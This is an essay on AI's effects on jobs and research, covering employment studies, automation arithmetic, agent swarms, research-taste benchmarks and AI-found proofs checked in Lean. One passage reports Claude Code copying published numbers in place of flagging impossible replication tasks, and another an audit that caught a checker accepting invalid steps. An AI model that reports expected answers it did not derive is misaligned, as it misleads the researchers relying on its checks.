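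Some customers want to deal with a person. A family arranging a funeral by video call may pay extra to talk to a human, even if an AI system would make fewer mistakes with the booking. If one family in ten feels that way, the funeral company can automate most of its calls but still needs some staff.

The law can also keep a capable system out of use. Goldfarb says that self-driving cars are already better than human drivers, but he still drives himself to work, partly because Canadian law requires it. Laws that protect employees may also make it harder for other people to find work. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) cites a study of 39 countries in which exposure to AI reduced job advertisements more where employment protection was stricter. Employers who expect to need fewer people later have a reason not to hire now if they can't easily dismiss staff.

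Better AI would lower some of these barriers even if rules and habits stayed the same. More reliable agents need less checking, and more capable ones might need less help finding their way around a firm's files. But better AI would not change a family's wish to talk to a person.

### How many workers are left

Suppose AI takes over a share s of the working time in an occupation, and the workers spend the time they save on the rest of the job. Output per worker is then multiplied by:

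1/(1 − s)

If AI takes over tasks that fill half of each worker's time, each worker produces twice as much, and if it takes over 90 per cent, each produces ten times as much. Checking the AI's work reduces the gain. If checking the automated half takes 30 per cent of the time that half used to take, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 of its former time, and output per worker rises by 54 per cent instead of 100.

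Employment depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. The elasticity of demand, e, measures this: at e = 2, a small price cut of 1 per cent raises sales by about 2 per cent. (It is a different quantity from the elasticity of substitution.) If prices fall in line with labour costs, the price becomes (1 − s) times what it was, and sales are multiplied by (1 − s)^(−e). Each unit needs only (1 − s) times as much labour, so employment is multiplied by:

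(1 − s)^(1 − e)

With s = 0.5, employment falls by 29 per cent at e = 0.5 and rises by 41 per cent at e = 1.5.

| Share of time automated | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −25% | −13% | 0 | +15% | +33% |
| 50% | −50% | −29% | 0 | +41% | +100% |
| 90% | −90% | −68% | 0 | +216% | +900% |

Payroll processing is probably near the left of the table, since a company with 300 employees won't run payroll more often just because it gets cheaper. Software may be further to the right, because many firms want programs they can't afford today.

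The right-hand columns are too optimistic for most industries, because labour is only part of the price. If wages make up 60 per cent of the price and AI replaces half the working time, the price falls by 30 per cent, not 50. At e = 1.5, sales then rise by 71 per cent, and employment falls by 15 per cent instead of rising by 41. To keep everyone employed, e would have to be above 1.9. The price also falls less if the firm keeps part of the saving as profit. Demand tends to become less elastic as people get as much as they want of a product, as happened with food. At s = 1 the formula no longer applies, because the product needs no labour.

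### The O-ring model

The calculation so far assumes that workers use their spare time to produce more. They might use it to do the remaining tasks better. The economist Michael Kremer described production in which one bad part ruins the whole, and named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Joshua Gans and Goldfarb have applied it to the tasks within one person's job. In its simplest form, the value of the work is the product of the quality of each task, with 1 meaning perfect:

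Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a consultant spends half of each week analysing a client's figures and the other half preparing advice. If she does both at a quality of 0.8, the work is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If an AI system takes over the analysis at the same quality, and she improves the advice to 0.95 by spending the whole week on it, the work is worth 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, or 19 per cent more. The firm still needs one consultant for each client.

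Her task also becomes more important as the analysis improves. With analysis at 0.8, improving the advice by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the value of the work. If a later system raises the analysis to 1, the same improvement adds 0.1. In this model, the firm can gain even from a system that does the analysis worse than she does. With analysis at 0.7 and her advice at 0.95, the work would be worth about 0.67, more than the original 0.64.

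This holds only if spending more time on the remaining task improves it. A translator who only has to approve a finished page can't usefully spend a week on it. Seth Benzell, one of the podcast's two hosts, suggested that workers in most jobs would find it hard to shift their effort, but Goldfarb disagreed. Hernæs and Kostøl cite Imas and Shukla, who argue that the number of distinct tasks in a job matters more than how exposed the average task is. A job built around one or two core tasks is at risk even if its average exposure looks low, while someone with 20 connected tasks is more likely to benefit. The consultant's advantage also lasts only until an AI system can give the advice.

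### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up and divided them into five groups.

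Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 per cent, so there was no mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

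Employment fell mostly because employers hired fewer young people, and base pay hardly changed. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that is written down, which new graduates have, more easily than knowledge gained from experience.

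The study doesn't establish that AI caused the gap. Two findings support AI as a cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. The researchers' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

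Even if AI caused the whole gap, the 19 per cent figure would overstate job losses. A graduate who becomes an electrician because she can't find work as a programmer lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other, so the comparison counts her twice.

Such switching might explain why unemployment has barely moved. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to compare the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't rise significantly, either in absolute terms or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. A wider measure that included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one was nearly two percentage points higher, but it didn't rise significantly either. The paper did find some evidence that unemployment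 had risen more in occupations that people can do remotely. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), an analysis for the Dallas Fed, found at most a slight effect on total unemployment, and a link between AI exposure and falling employment only for younger workers.

The household survey is less useful for checking whether young people find it harder to enter exposed jobs. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that about 2.7 per cent of 22- to 25-year-olds without work used to move into the most exposed occupations each month. That rate has hardly changed relative to the rate for people aged 30 to 49, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of more than a quarter.

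Evidence from other countries is mixed. Hernæs and Kostøl used records of every private-sector employee in Norway, where people use AI more than almost anywhere else. From October 2022 to February 2026, employment grew by 0.1 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 per cent in the least exposed. Young software developers lost ground, but young workers in exposed occupations as a whole did not clearly do so. A Swedish study found a 5.5 per cent fall in employment for the youngest workers in exposed jobs by early 2025, though it attributes part of the decline in job advertisements to higher interest rates.

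Denmark provides the strongest evidence against AI as the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 people to official records and found that using chatbots had no effect on earnings or employment, ruling out effects larger than 2 per cent. Young Danes' employment had fallen much as it had in the US, but workplaces that adopted AI did not account for the fall. Those workplaces did reorganise tasks and create new AI-related roles, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). This kind of comparison can still miss an effect of AI because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, firms may act in anticipation. An employer that hasn't yet bought any AI tools might already be putting off hiring juniors.

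### Remote hiring

Schubert's study is the most direct evidence on remote work. It uses nearly all online job advertisements in the US from January 2010 to September 2024. Some firms, such as software companies, may be more likely to adopt both remote work and AI, which would make a direct comparison of remote and office-based firms misleading. Schubert therefore looked for outside pressure to offer remote work, such as long commutes where a firm recruits, or competing employers who already offered it. Firms pushed into remote work by these pressures adopted AI faster. Increasing the remote share by 10 percentage points raised the share of advertisements listing generative AI skills by at least 0.6 percentage points by 2024.

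He then looked at AI's effect on remote hiring. He compared the tenth of firms whose work AI could most easily automate with a weighted mix of other firms whose remote hiring had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, the exposed firms' remote hiring fell by about 19 per cent relative to the comparison group. Their hiring fell across all positions, but it fell most for remote jobs.

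UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* presents the fall in remote jobs as AI taking them over. Schubert gives a partly different explanation, that when AI does the routine work, the remaining tasks need more judgement, and managers can guide those decisions better in person. Some of the missing remote jobs may therefore have been moved back to the office. Consistent with this, the fall was smaller at firms with better managers and communication.

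The method accounts for earlier trends, but not for other shocks that hit the exposed firms around the time ChatGPT was released. Schubert also used data on job advertisements rather than hires, and measured how suitable a firm's work was for AI rather than whether the firm used it. The data end before agents could do much office work by themselves.

### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US tried to count jobs that employers never created. They estimated that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. So more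 than half of the shortfall is growth that didn't happen.

This figure measures how far the number of jobs fell short of a trend, so a different starting year would change it. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Their figures on junior jobs point more specifically to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, but in the economy as a whole that share was virtually unchanged.

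Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Using a model meant to include such effects, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in June. But the layoff count may include cuts that companies blamed on AI and would have made anyway.

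The monthly figures suggest that job-cut announcements are a poor measure of automation. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40 per cent of all announced cuts, but only 1,265 in October, although AI systems had not become less capable. Employers may also make some of these cuts to pay for AI, even if AI isn't doing the work. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, said in April that the money for those jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing them.

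The people who lose their jobs to AI may be different from those who aren't being hired. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. The payroll data show few such layoffs, so AI could be preventing young people from getting hired while a smaller number of older people lose their jobs to it.

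Recent job advertisements, by contrast, suggest that demand for white-collar workers is growing. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Layoffs stayed near historic lows at 1 per cent of jobs. But the rate of hiring didn't change, and advertisements have become a less reliable sign of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs they don't intend to fill.

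### Productivity

If AI were doing a large share of the country's work, official figures for output per hour should show it. The Federal Reserve staff paper found that they don't clearly show it so far. But the bottleneck formula suggests that a modest effect would be hard to see. If a quarter of workers handed AI the work that takes up 5 per cent of their time, national output per hour would rise by only about 1.3 per cent. Spread over three years, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which changes in investment or in the mix of industries could easily hide.

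Data from individual workplaces don't settle the matter. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a report by the analytics company ActivTrak that people who use AI on the job work 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. AI might create work, or busy people might be more likely to try it. Either way, longer hours can raise a person's output without raising output per hour.

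### Slow adoption, or an effect that has only begun

These figures may mean that premise 3 is failing for now because employers are slow to use what AI can do. The Census Bureau found that only 25 per cent of US workplaces used AI at all in late 2026, and growth in AI use has slowed among those with fewer than ten employees. One would expect this if setup and checking costs were the main obstacles. AI's largest measurable effect on jobs so far may even be positive. Goldman estimates that construction employment connected to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

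The other reading is that the effect has only begun. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier, and the gap for young workers is still growing. The data also lag behind the technology. Even the payroll study ends in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra could finish a week's work on a software task. Organisations also take time to reorganise around a new tool.

Goldman's Joseph Briggs gives a reason why job losses might come suddenly. In past decades, the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, was stable while the economy grew, then fell sharply in recessions and didn't recover. Briggs also studied 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies and found that each one-percentage-point rise in national unemployment was associated with an extra 4 per cent fall in employment in those occupations over five years. He forecasts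 that AI will displace up to 9 per cent of workers and that slower hiring will reduce employment by another 3 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

That forecast assumes AI eventually raises productivity by 15 per cent. In the bottleneck formula, this corresponds to AI taking over about 13 per cent of working time, far less than Suleyman predicts for professional work alone. If premise 2 came true, Goldman's figure would probably be much too low.

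The two readings can both be right, since slow adoption is one reason an effect might arrive late. A recession would help to tell them apart, because it would give firms that had put off automating a reason to do it. Rehiring during the recovery would favor the first reading, while a recovery in output without the return of office jobs would favor the second. Even in that second case, it would be hard to say how many of the jobs were lost to AI, because companies also used earlier recessions to close their less productive departments.

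## Which parts of research are done on a computer

If AI systems took over most office jobs, they would also take over research only if research is itself computer-based work, which is premise 4. Aschenbrenner defended that premise only for AI research. To test it for other fields, one can divide research into steps and ask whether each step is done on a computer and whether its result can be checked easily. Easy checking makes it easy to train AI systems to do the work.

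| Step | Does it pass through a computer? | Can someone check the result cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Mostly, though some questions start with a surprise in the laboratory | No, its worth may take years to show |
| Reading | Yes, where the literature is online and open to machines | Partly: software can confirm that a cited paper exists, but not that the search missed nothing |
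| Forming a hypothesis | Yes | Only by testing it |
| Designing a test | Yes | Partly, since many flaws appear only when the test runs |
| Running the test | Depends on the field | Usually, as far as whether it ran as planned |
| Analysing the data | Yes | Partly: anyone can rerun the code, but that doesn't show the method was right |
| Checking | Yes for proofs and calculations, no for repeating a laboratory experiment | Yes for formal proofs, partly for the rest |
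| Writing | Yes | Partly: a reader can compare the claims with the data, but clarity is a matter of judgement |
| Persuading others | Partly: through papers and referee reports, but also at conferences | No, except by waiting to see who uses the work |

Most steps of research are done on a computer, so premise 4 looks nearly true. But running the test often isn't, and it can take most of the time. Suppose a drug study takes five years, four of them spent following patients. If AI did everything else instantly, the study would still take four years.

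Agents already do some of the analysis well. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave agents the data and code behind 54 papers and asked for 221 results. Claude Code got 93.4 per cent of the results right, and every result right for 78 per cent of the papers. The test was favourable because the researchers had already confirmed that the code gave the published results. The exceptions were ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, and Claude Code recognised all ten. When it also had the published paper, it recognised only 63 per cent of them and tended to copy the published number instead, so an agent that has seen the expected answer is a poor independent check.

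Economists often have to choose a method as well as apply it. A paper by Serafin Grundl, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), compares AI systems' and economists' answers to the same questions about cause and effect. The two groups' median estimates were similar, but the economists produced more extreme estimates.

In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), the sociologist Yongjun Zhang argues that every step of research includes some work that researchers can delegate and some that they can't. Zhang's example is a method that compares places before and after a change, such as a new law in one of two states. An agent can write the code, but the method assumes that the two states would have changed in the same way without the law. Judging whether that is true takes knowledge of the states, some of which nobody has written down.

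### Counting researchers' tasks

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett tried to measure how much of research is reasoning. They took the 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists and "guessed" that 6 needed only abstract reasoning, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability. Those 6 included writing articles, applying for grants and advising doctors, but only one of the five most important tasks.

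They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that need someone to be physically present. They concluded that a system that only reasons well could not take over research, because much of the work is handling physical things and managing long projects.

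Erdil and Barnett's 6 out of 14 counts the medical research tasks that involve abstract reasoning, a narrower category than computer-based work. They answered "no" for planning and directing studies, which a manager could do by email and video call. Four of their other "no" answers clearly involve laboratory work, such as preparing tissue samples. The remaining three, such as investigating the causes of diseases, could mean either data analysis or bench work. Erdil and Barnett answered "yes" for teaching laboratory procedures, which usually happens in a laboratory. Between 6 and 10 of the 14 tasks are computer-based, depending on how one reads the list.

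Weighting each task by its importance score makes little difference, lowering the share that needs only reasoning from 43 to 40 per cent. The top-ranked task is following safety procedures with toxic materials, which is very important, but its rank doesn't show how much time scientists spend on it.

Using a language model to label the tasks adds uncertainty. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a study in which three leading models, given the same instructions for rating tasks, agreed on only 57 to 73 per cent of the labels. When they used their own, more detailed instructions, different models' scores for the same tasks had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. Clear instructions therefore seem to help, although scores can correlate closely even if one model rates everything higher. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found that switching to an older version of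 the same model had a larger effect on which roles looked exposed to AI than switching between current models from different companies. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove the labels right, because the models could share a bias. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) noted in *Nine Raters, One Index* that their comparison of nine models could not detect a bias common to all of them.

Because agents have improved at long software tasks, the distinction between reasoning and complex computer use matters much less than it did in early 2025. Of the three categories, the physical one has held up best, since tasks such as preparing a tissue sample require more than better software.

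### What each field has to wait for

Fields differ most in how they run their tests, so it is more useful to sort them by what they have to wait for:

| The field waits for | Examples | What agents could do without waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | Pure mathematics, theory of algorithms | Everything, including the check if the proof is formal |
| Compute | Machine learning, climate modelling | Everything except the runs themselves |
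| Laboratory work | Catalysis, cell biology | Reading, design and analysis |
| Time in the world | Clinical trials, ecology | Reading, design and analysis of earlier data |
| Access to people | Ethnography, interviews with officials | Reading and analysis of existing records |

Money shortens some of these waits more than others. A research group can buy more chips or, increasingly, robots for bench work, but it can't finish a five-year follow-up in one year, whatever its budget. Many projects have to wait more than once, for example when a drug candidate goes from a simulation to a cell culture and then to a trial.

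Online psychology falls in between. It studies people, but researchers can recruit, test and pay them online. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a system called Auto-Psych that writes theories of behaviour as computer programs, fits them to data, designs experiments to tell them apart, runs those experiments online with real people and analyses the answers. In three well-studied areas, including how people judge whether a sequence is random, its theories predicted behaviour better than the leading published ones.

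The human part of such a study can be small. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), an earlier system took about 17 hours, not counting data collection, to plan, analyse and write up an experiment with 288 participants. But both systems worked on questions that can be studied through a web browser, and Auto-Psych's theories were easy to score against people's answers. Finding out whether a parenting course helps children at school would mean waiting for the children to grow up. Zhang's own research software automates most of the work on existing data, but a person still has to collect new data and get ethical approval.

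### What a swarm of agents produced

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University describe testing AI agents in several fields at once. They gave swarms, or large groups of cooperating agents, a short description of a topic or a whole field, access to papers and software, and an instruction to make correct, useful progress and not stop. A fresh agent had to review every result. Gusev and Bernal Neira supplied no scientific ideas and corrected none of the science. Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, through subscriptions that cost $800 a month in total. At the per-use prices companies usually pay, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

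Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers and finished drafts of 22 of them. These were in five theoretical areas, including optimisation and thermodynamics, where the research needs only proofs and calculations. In catalysis, which depends on laboratory work, the same procedure produced only proposals for eight programmes of experiments, and nobody has run any of them.

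Gusev and Bernal Neira consider most of the output solid work of ordinary importance. They have not reviewed most of the output, but they found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and a proof checker has confirmed some of the results. A full review would take one person about 160 working days at three days for each of the 53 papers and programmes, and they think three days is probably too few.

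One error shows why the review matters. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 optimisation test problems. Before any person had looked at the work, an agent audited it and found that the program checking the certificates had accepted invalid steps. The final draft reports certified bounds for 203 problems.

Other researchers also expect checking to become the slow step. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 British and American scientists in which 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

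### Taste and originality

The swarms chose their own problems, but nobody has reviewed whether they chose good ones. Researchers use the word "taste" for knowing which questions and experiments are worth the effort, and many of them think it will be the hardest part of research for AI. Tests of taste give very different results depending on whether the researcher or the AI system chooses the problem.

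AI does best when the problem is already defined. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight AI research problems. Each model decided which experiments to run, and the same programming agent always carried them out, so the models' coding skill made no difference. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a given result and a model needed 20, the model scored 2 for taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. However, the researchers deliberately chose problems on which each experiment gave quick, clear feedback.

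AI does worse when it has to decide what to investigate. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose five small experiments inspired by each paper and rank them by how worthwhile they were. Another agent then tried to run all 415. AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 5 per cent opened a new direction. A model's first choice matched the judges' first choice 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. Choosing the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. Kanke didn't test human researchers, who may not be much better at ranking their own ideas.

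*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by models with the papers people published in 2026. The models were given the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. Their proposals' ideas matched the new papers only 18 per cent as well as the new papers matched one another. The models often found the same problems as human researchers but rarely proposed the same way of tackling them.

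This measure favors common ideas, since it would count a brilliant idea that nobody else had as a failure. Zhong and colleagues checked for this by asking experts to rate proposals without knowing their source, and the experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper. A more serious problem is that several of the models were small or old, and the models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the newer ones. It would be surprising if models' taste had got worse while nearly every other ability improved, so the score may partly measure something other than taste.

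Experts have also judged complete papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the starting points of two real projects and asked the researchers who had done those projects to review the results. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the reviewers criticised the choice of experiments and the lack of anything new. In economics, a project in Zurich has used AI systems to write 912 papers from start to finish, including choosing the questions. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that human papers win 82.9 per cent of comparisons with these AI papers. However, the human papers came from two leading journals, and most economists' work would probably lose to them too.

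Taste may be hard for AI because feedback on it is slow and unclear, as it is for winning court cases. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a lack of clear signals for learning or measuring taste, and cites attempts to use substitutes such as how quickly a paper gathers citations. If this explanation is right, AI systems will learn taste later than other research skills, but it is not a different kind of skill. The strong result on TasteVal, where feedback was quick, fits this explanation.

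Zhang thinks originality is different in kind, and that AI can express and recombine theories but not create them. His example is the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1973 argument that people benefit especially from their weak ties (acquaintances rather than close friends). Zhang says nobody could have derived this from earlier work on networks. Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that most human research also recombines what is known, and that anyone can check whether a result is correct, new and useful without asking who produced it. They cite a study of almost 18 million papers, which found that the most cited ones mixed conventional knowledge with an unusual combination of earlier work.

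Recent AI proofs of open problems make it hard to maintain that AI can't produce anything new. Zhang could answer that a proof settles a question someone else had asked, whereas Granovetter found a new way of looking at society. The difference is real, but Zhang offers no test for telling a new theory from a clever recombination, so it is unclear what an AI system would have to do to prove him wrong. He also concedes that expressing existing theory well is enough for most of what social scientists publish. So by his account, AI might be able to produce most published social science, but not the few papers that matter most.

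### What people would still be paid for

Gusev and Bernal Neira ask why a university would pay a salary if the same money spent on computing produced more results. They consider the usual answers and find none of them sufficient:

- **Choosing problems and taste.** These are real contributions, but the agents chose problems without help.
- **Accountability.** Someone has to answer for a result used in medicine or engineering. But if that person can't check the work, the signature protects nobody.
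- **The physical world.** Experiments, patients and field sites still need people. The two researchers think this is the best answer today, but it protects only the experiment itself and not the reading, planning and analysis around it.

They expect institutions to pay people less for producing results and more for understanding them, checking them and deciding where research should go. Demand for researchers could grow, because more questions are worth asking when results cost less, much as Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. They admit that agents might also take over understanding and checking results and choosing research directions, and that they can't say how researchers would then spend their days.

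Until recently, researchers had to understand much of a result to produce it. Now an agent can produce a proof, and a computer can confirm it, before anyone has read it. Whether that counts as automating research depends on what the research is for. A cancer cure would still help patients if nobody understood how agents found it, but an explanation of how the universe began is of little use if nobody understands it. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) similarly argues that science has a purpose beyond producing solutions.

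Understanding also has practical uses. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that people who know a field can notice when it is heading in the wrong direction, or when a correct result is too dangerous to release. Adding AI reviewers only partly replaces this understanding, because similar models make similar mistakes. In one study they cite, a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only about two independent judges.

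If people have to understand results before using them, their reading speed limits the process. A person who spends three days on each paper can review about 75 a year, however fast the agents write. AI could help by explaining the results, but the early evidence on AI as a teacher is mixed. In an experiment that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, students with unrestricted access to a language model did better on their exercises but worse once they lost access. An AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers avoided that harm, but students who used it did no better afterwards than students who had used no AI.

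## Mathematics and theory

Mathematicians and other theorists work almost entirely by reading, thinking and calculating, and don't have to wait for patients to recover or cell cultures to grow. Their fields therefore test whether AI can do research that requires no physical work, and any failure there couldn't be attributed to a lack of robots.

In June 2026, thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI systems' answers to ten difficult problems. Across four systems, seven of the ten got a passing grade (Johnson, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

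### How an AI system finds and checks a proof

A language model can write a page of mathematics that reads well and contains a false step, so systems that search for proofs use many of their agents to look for mistakes. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), describes how Google's system Cogentic does this:

1. A coordinating agent divides the problem into several lines of attack and gives them to separate agents, which work in parallel.
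2. Each of these agents writes a draft proof in ordinary mathematical language.
3. Reviewing agents go through every draft. They assume that each step is wrong and each citation is invented until they have established otherwise. Other reviewers compare all the drafts from the same round, looking for a mistake they share.
4. The system keeps a permanent record of any intermediate result that survives review, even if the rest of the draft was wrong. It also records dead ends so that later agents can avoid them.
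5. The coordinator starts another round. It may not guess the answer or favour one approach, which presumably stops an early hunch from sending every agent the same way.
6. Once a complete proof survives review, agents translate it into Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic.

The translation also involves a search. In *Eureka* (2026), an agent tests each step in Lean and uses the response to revise it before adding it to the proof. Several agents work separately on the same theorem, and the system cancels the others as soon as one has a verified proof.

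Agents can get stuck on a proof because they need a hint, because the intermediate result they are trying to prove is false, or because the whole plan is bad. Many earlier systems couldn't tell these cases apart and kept breaking the problem into smaller pieces. In *Maestro*, Zhou (2026) had each agent report the reason for its failure to a coordinator that could see the whole proof and change the plan. With Claude Opus 5, this system proved 34 of 48 theorems from recent research, while the same model in an ordinary programming agent proved 19.

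Translating mathematical results into Lean used to take people a very long time. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) mentions one well-known project that took a community of volunteers about 18 months. OpenAI now releases some results with a finished Lean version.

Lean can't check whether the theorem it has verified is the one people care about. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean version leaves out the requirement that the second number be prime. The theorem is then trivial, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A program called Comparator can confirm that an agent hasn't altered the agreed statement or its definitions, but someone still has to make sure that the agreed statement was right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) identifies this as a step that still needs human review. It is usually a small job compared with checking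 the proof, since a one-page statement may have a hundred-page proof.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 other researchers had brought the exponent down to 2.371. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many experts thought 2 was the lowest possible exponent.

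OpenAI's model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. It first found a faster method, which OpenAI published in early October. A proof that no method can do better followed in late November. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that, by the second result, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, whose product has a million entries, the minimum is about 2.8 million.

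The second proof works by contradiction. Anyone with a better method could use it to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem limits how small these networks can get, so the better method can't exist. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had doubted that the exponent was 2, but was still astonished that anyone could prove it was higher. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he never expected such a proof to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the central open problem of computer science.

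People had been asking this question since the 1960s. OpenAI included the faster method in a batch of 372 results released on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so for most of the others, outsiders can't tell whether the prompt contained a useful hint. Maier's account of the November proof doesn't mention how much anyone guided it.

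### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at some problems, such as factoring large numbers, because the input has a hidden pattern. Random inputs have no such pattern. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that polynomials have a property which would imply that quantum computers have no exponential advantage in answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs. Speed here means how many times the computer has to read its input.

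If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the input's bits, of degree at most 2T. The conjecture is about the influence of each bit, which is the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

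Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.04/2 = 0.02. The same reasoning gives 0.02 for x₂.

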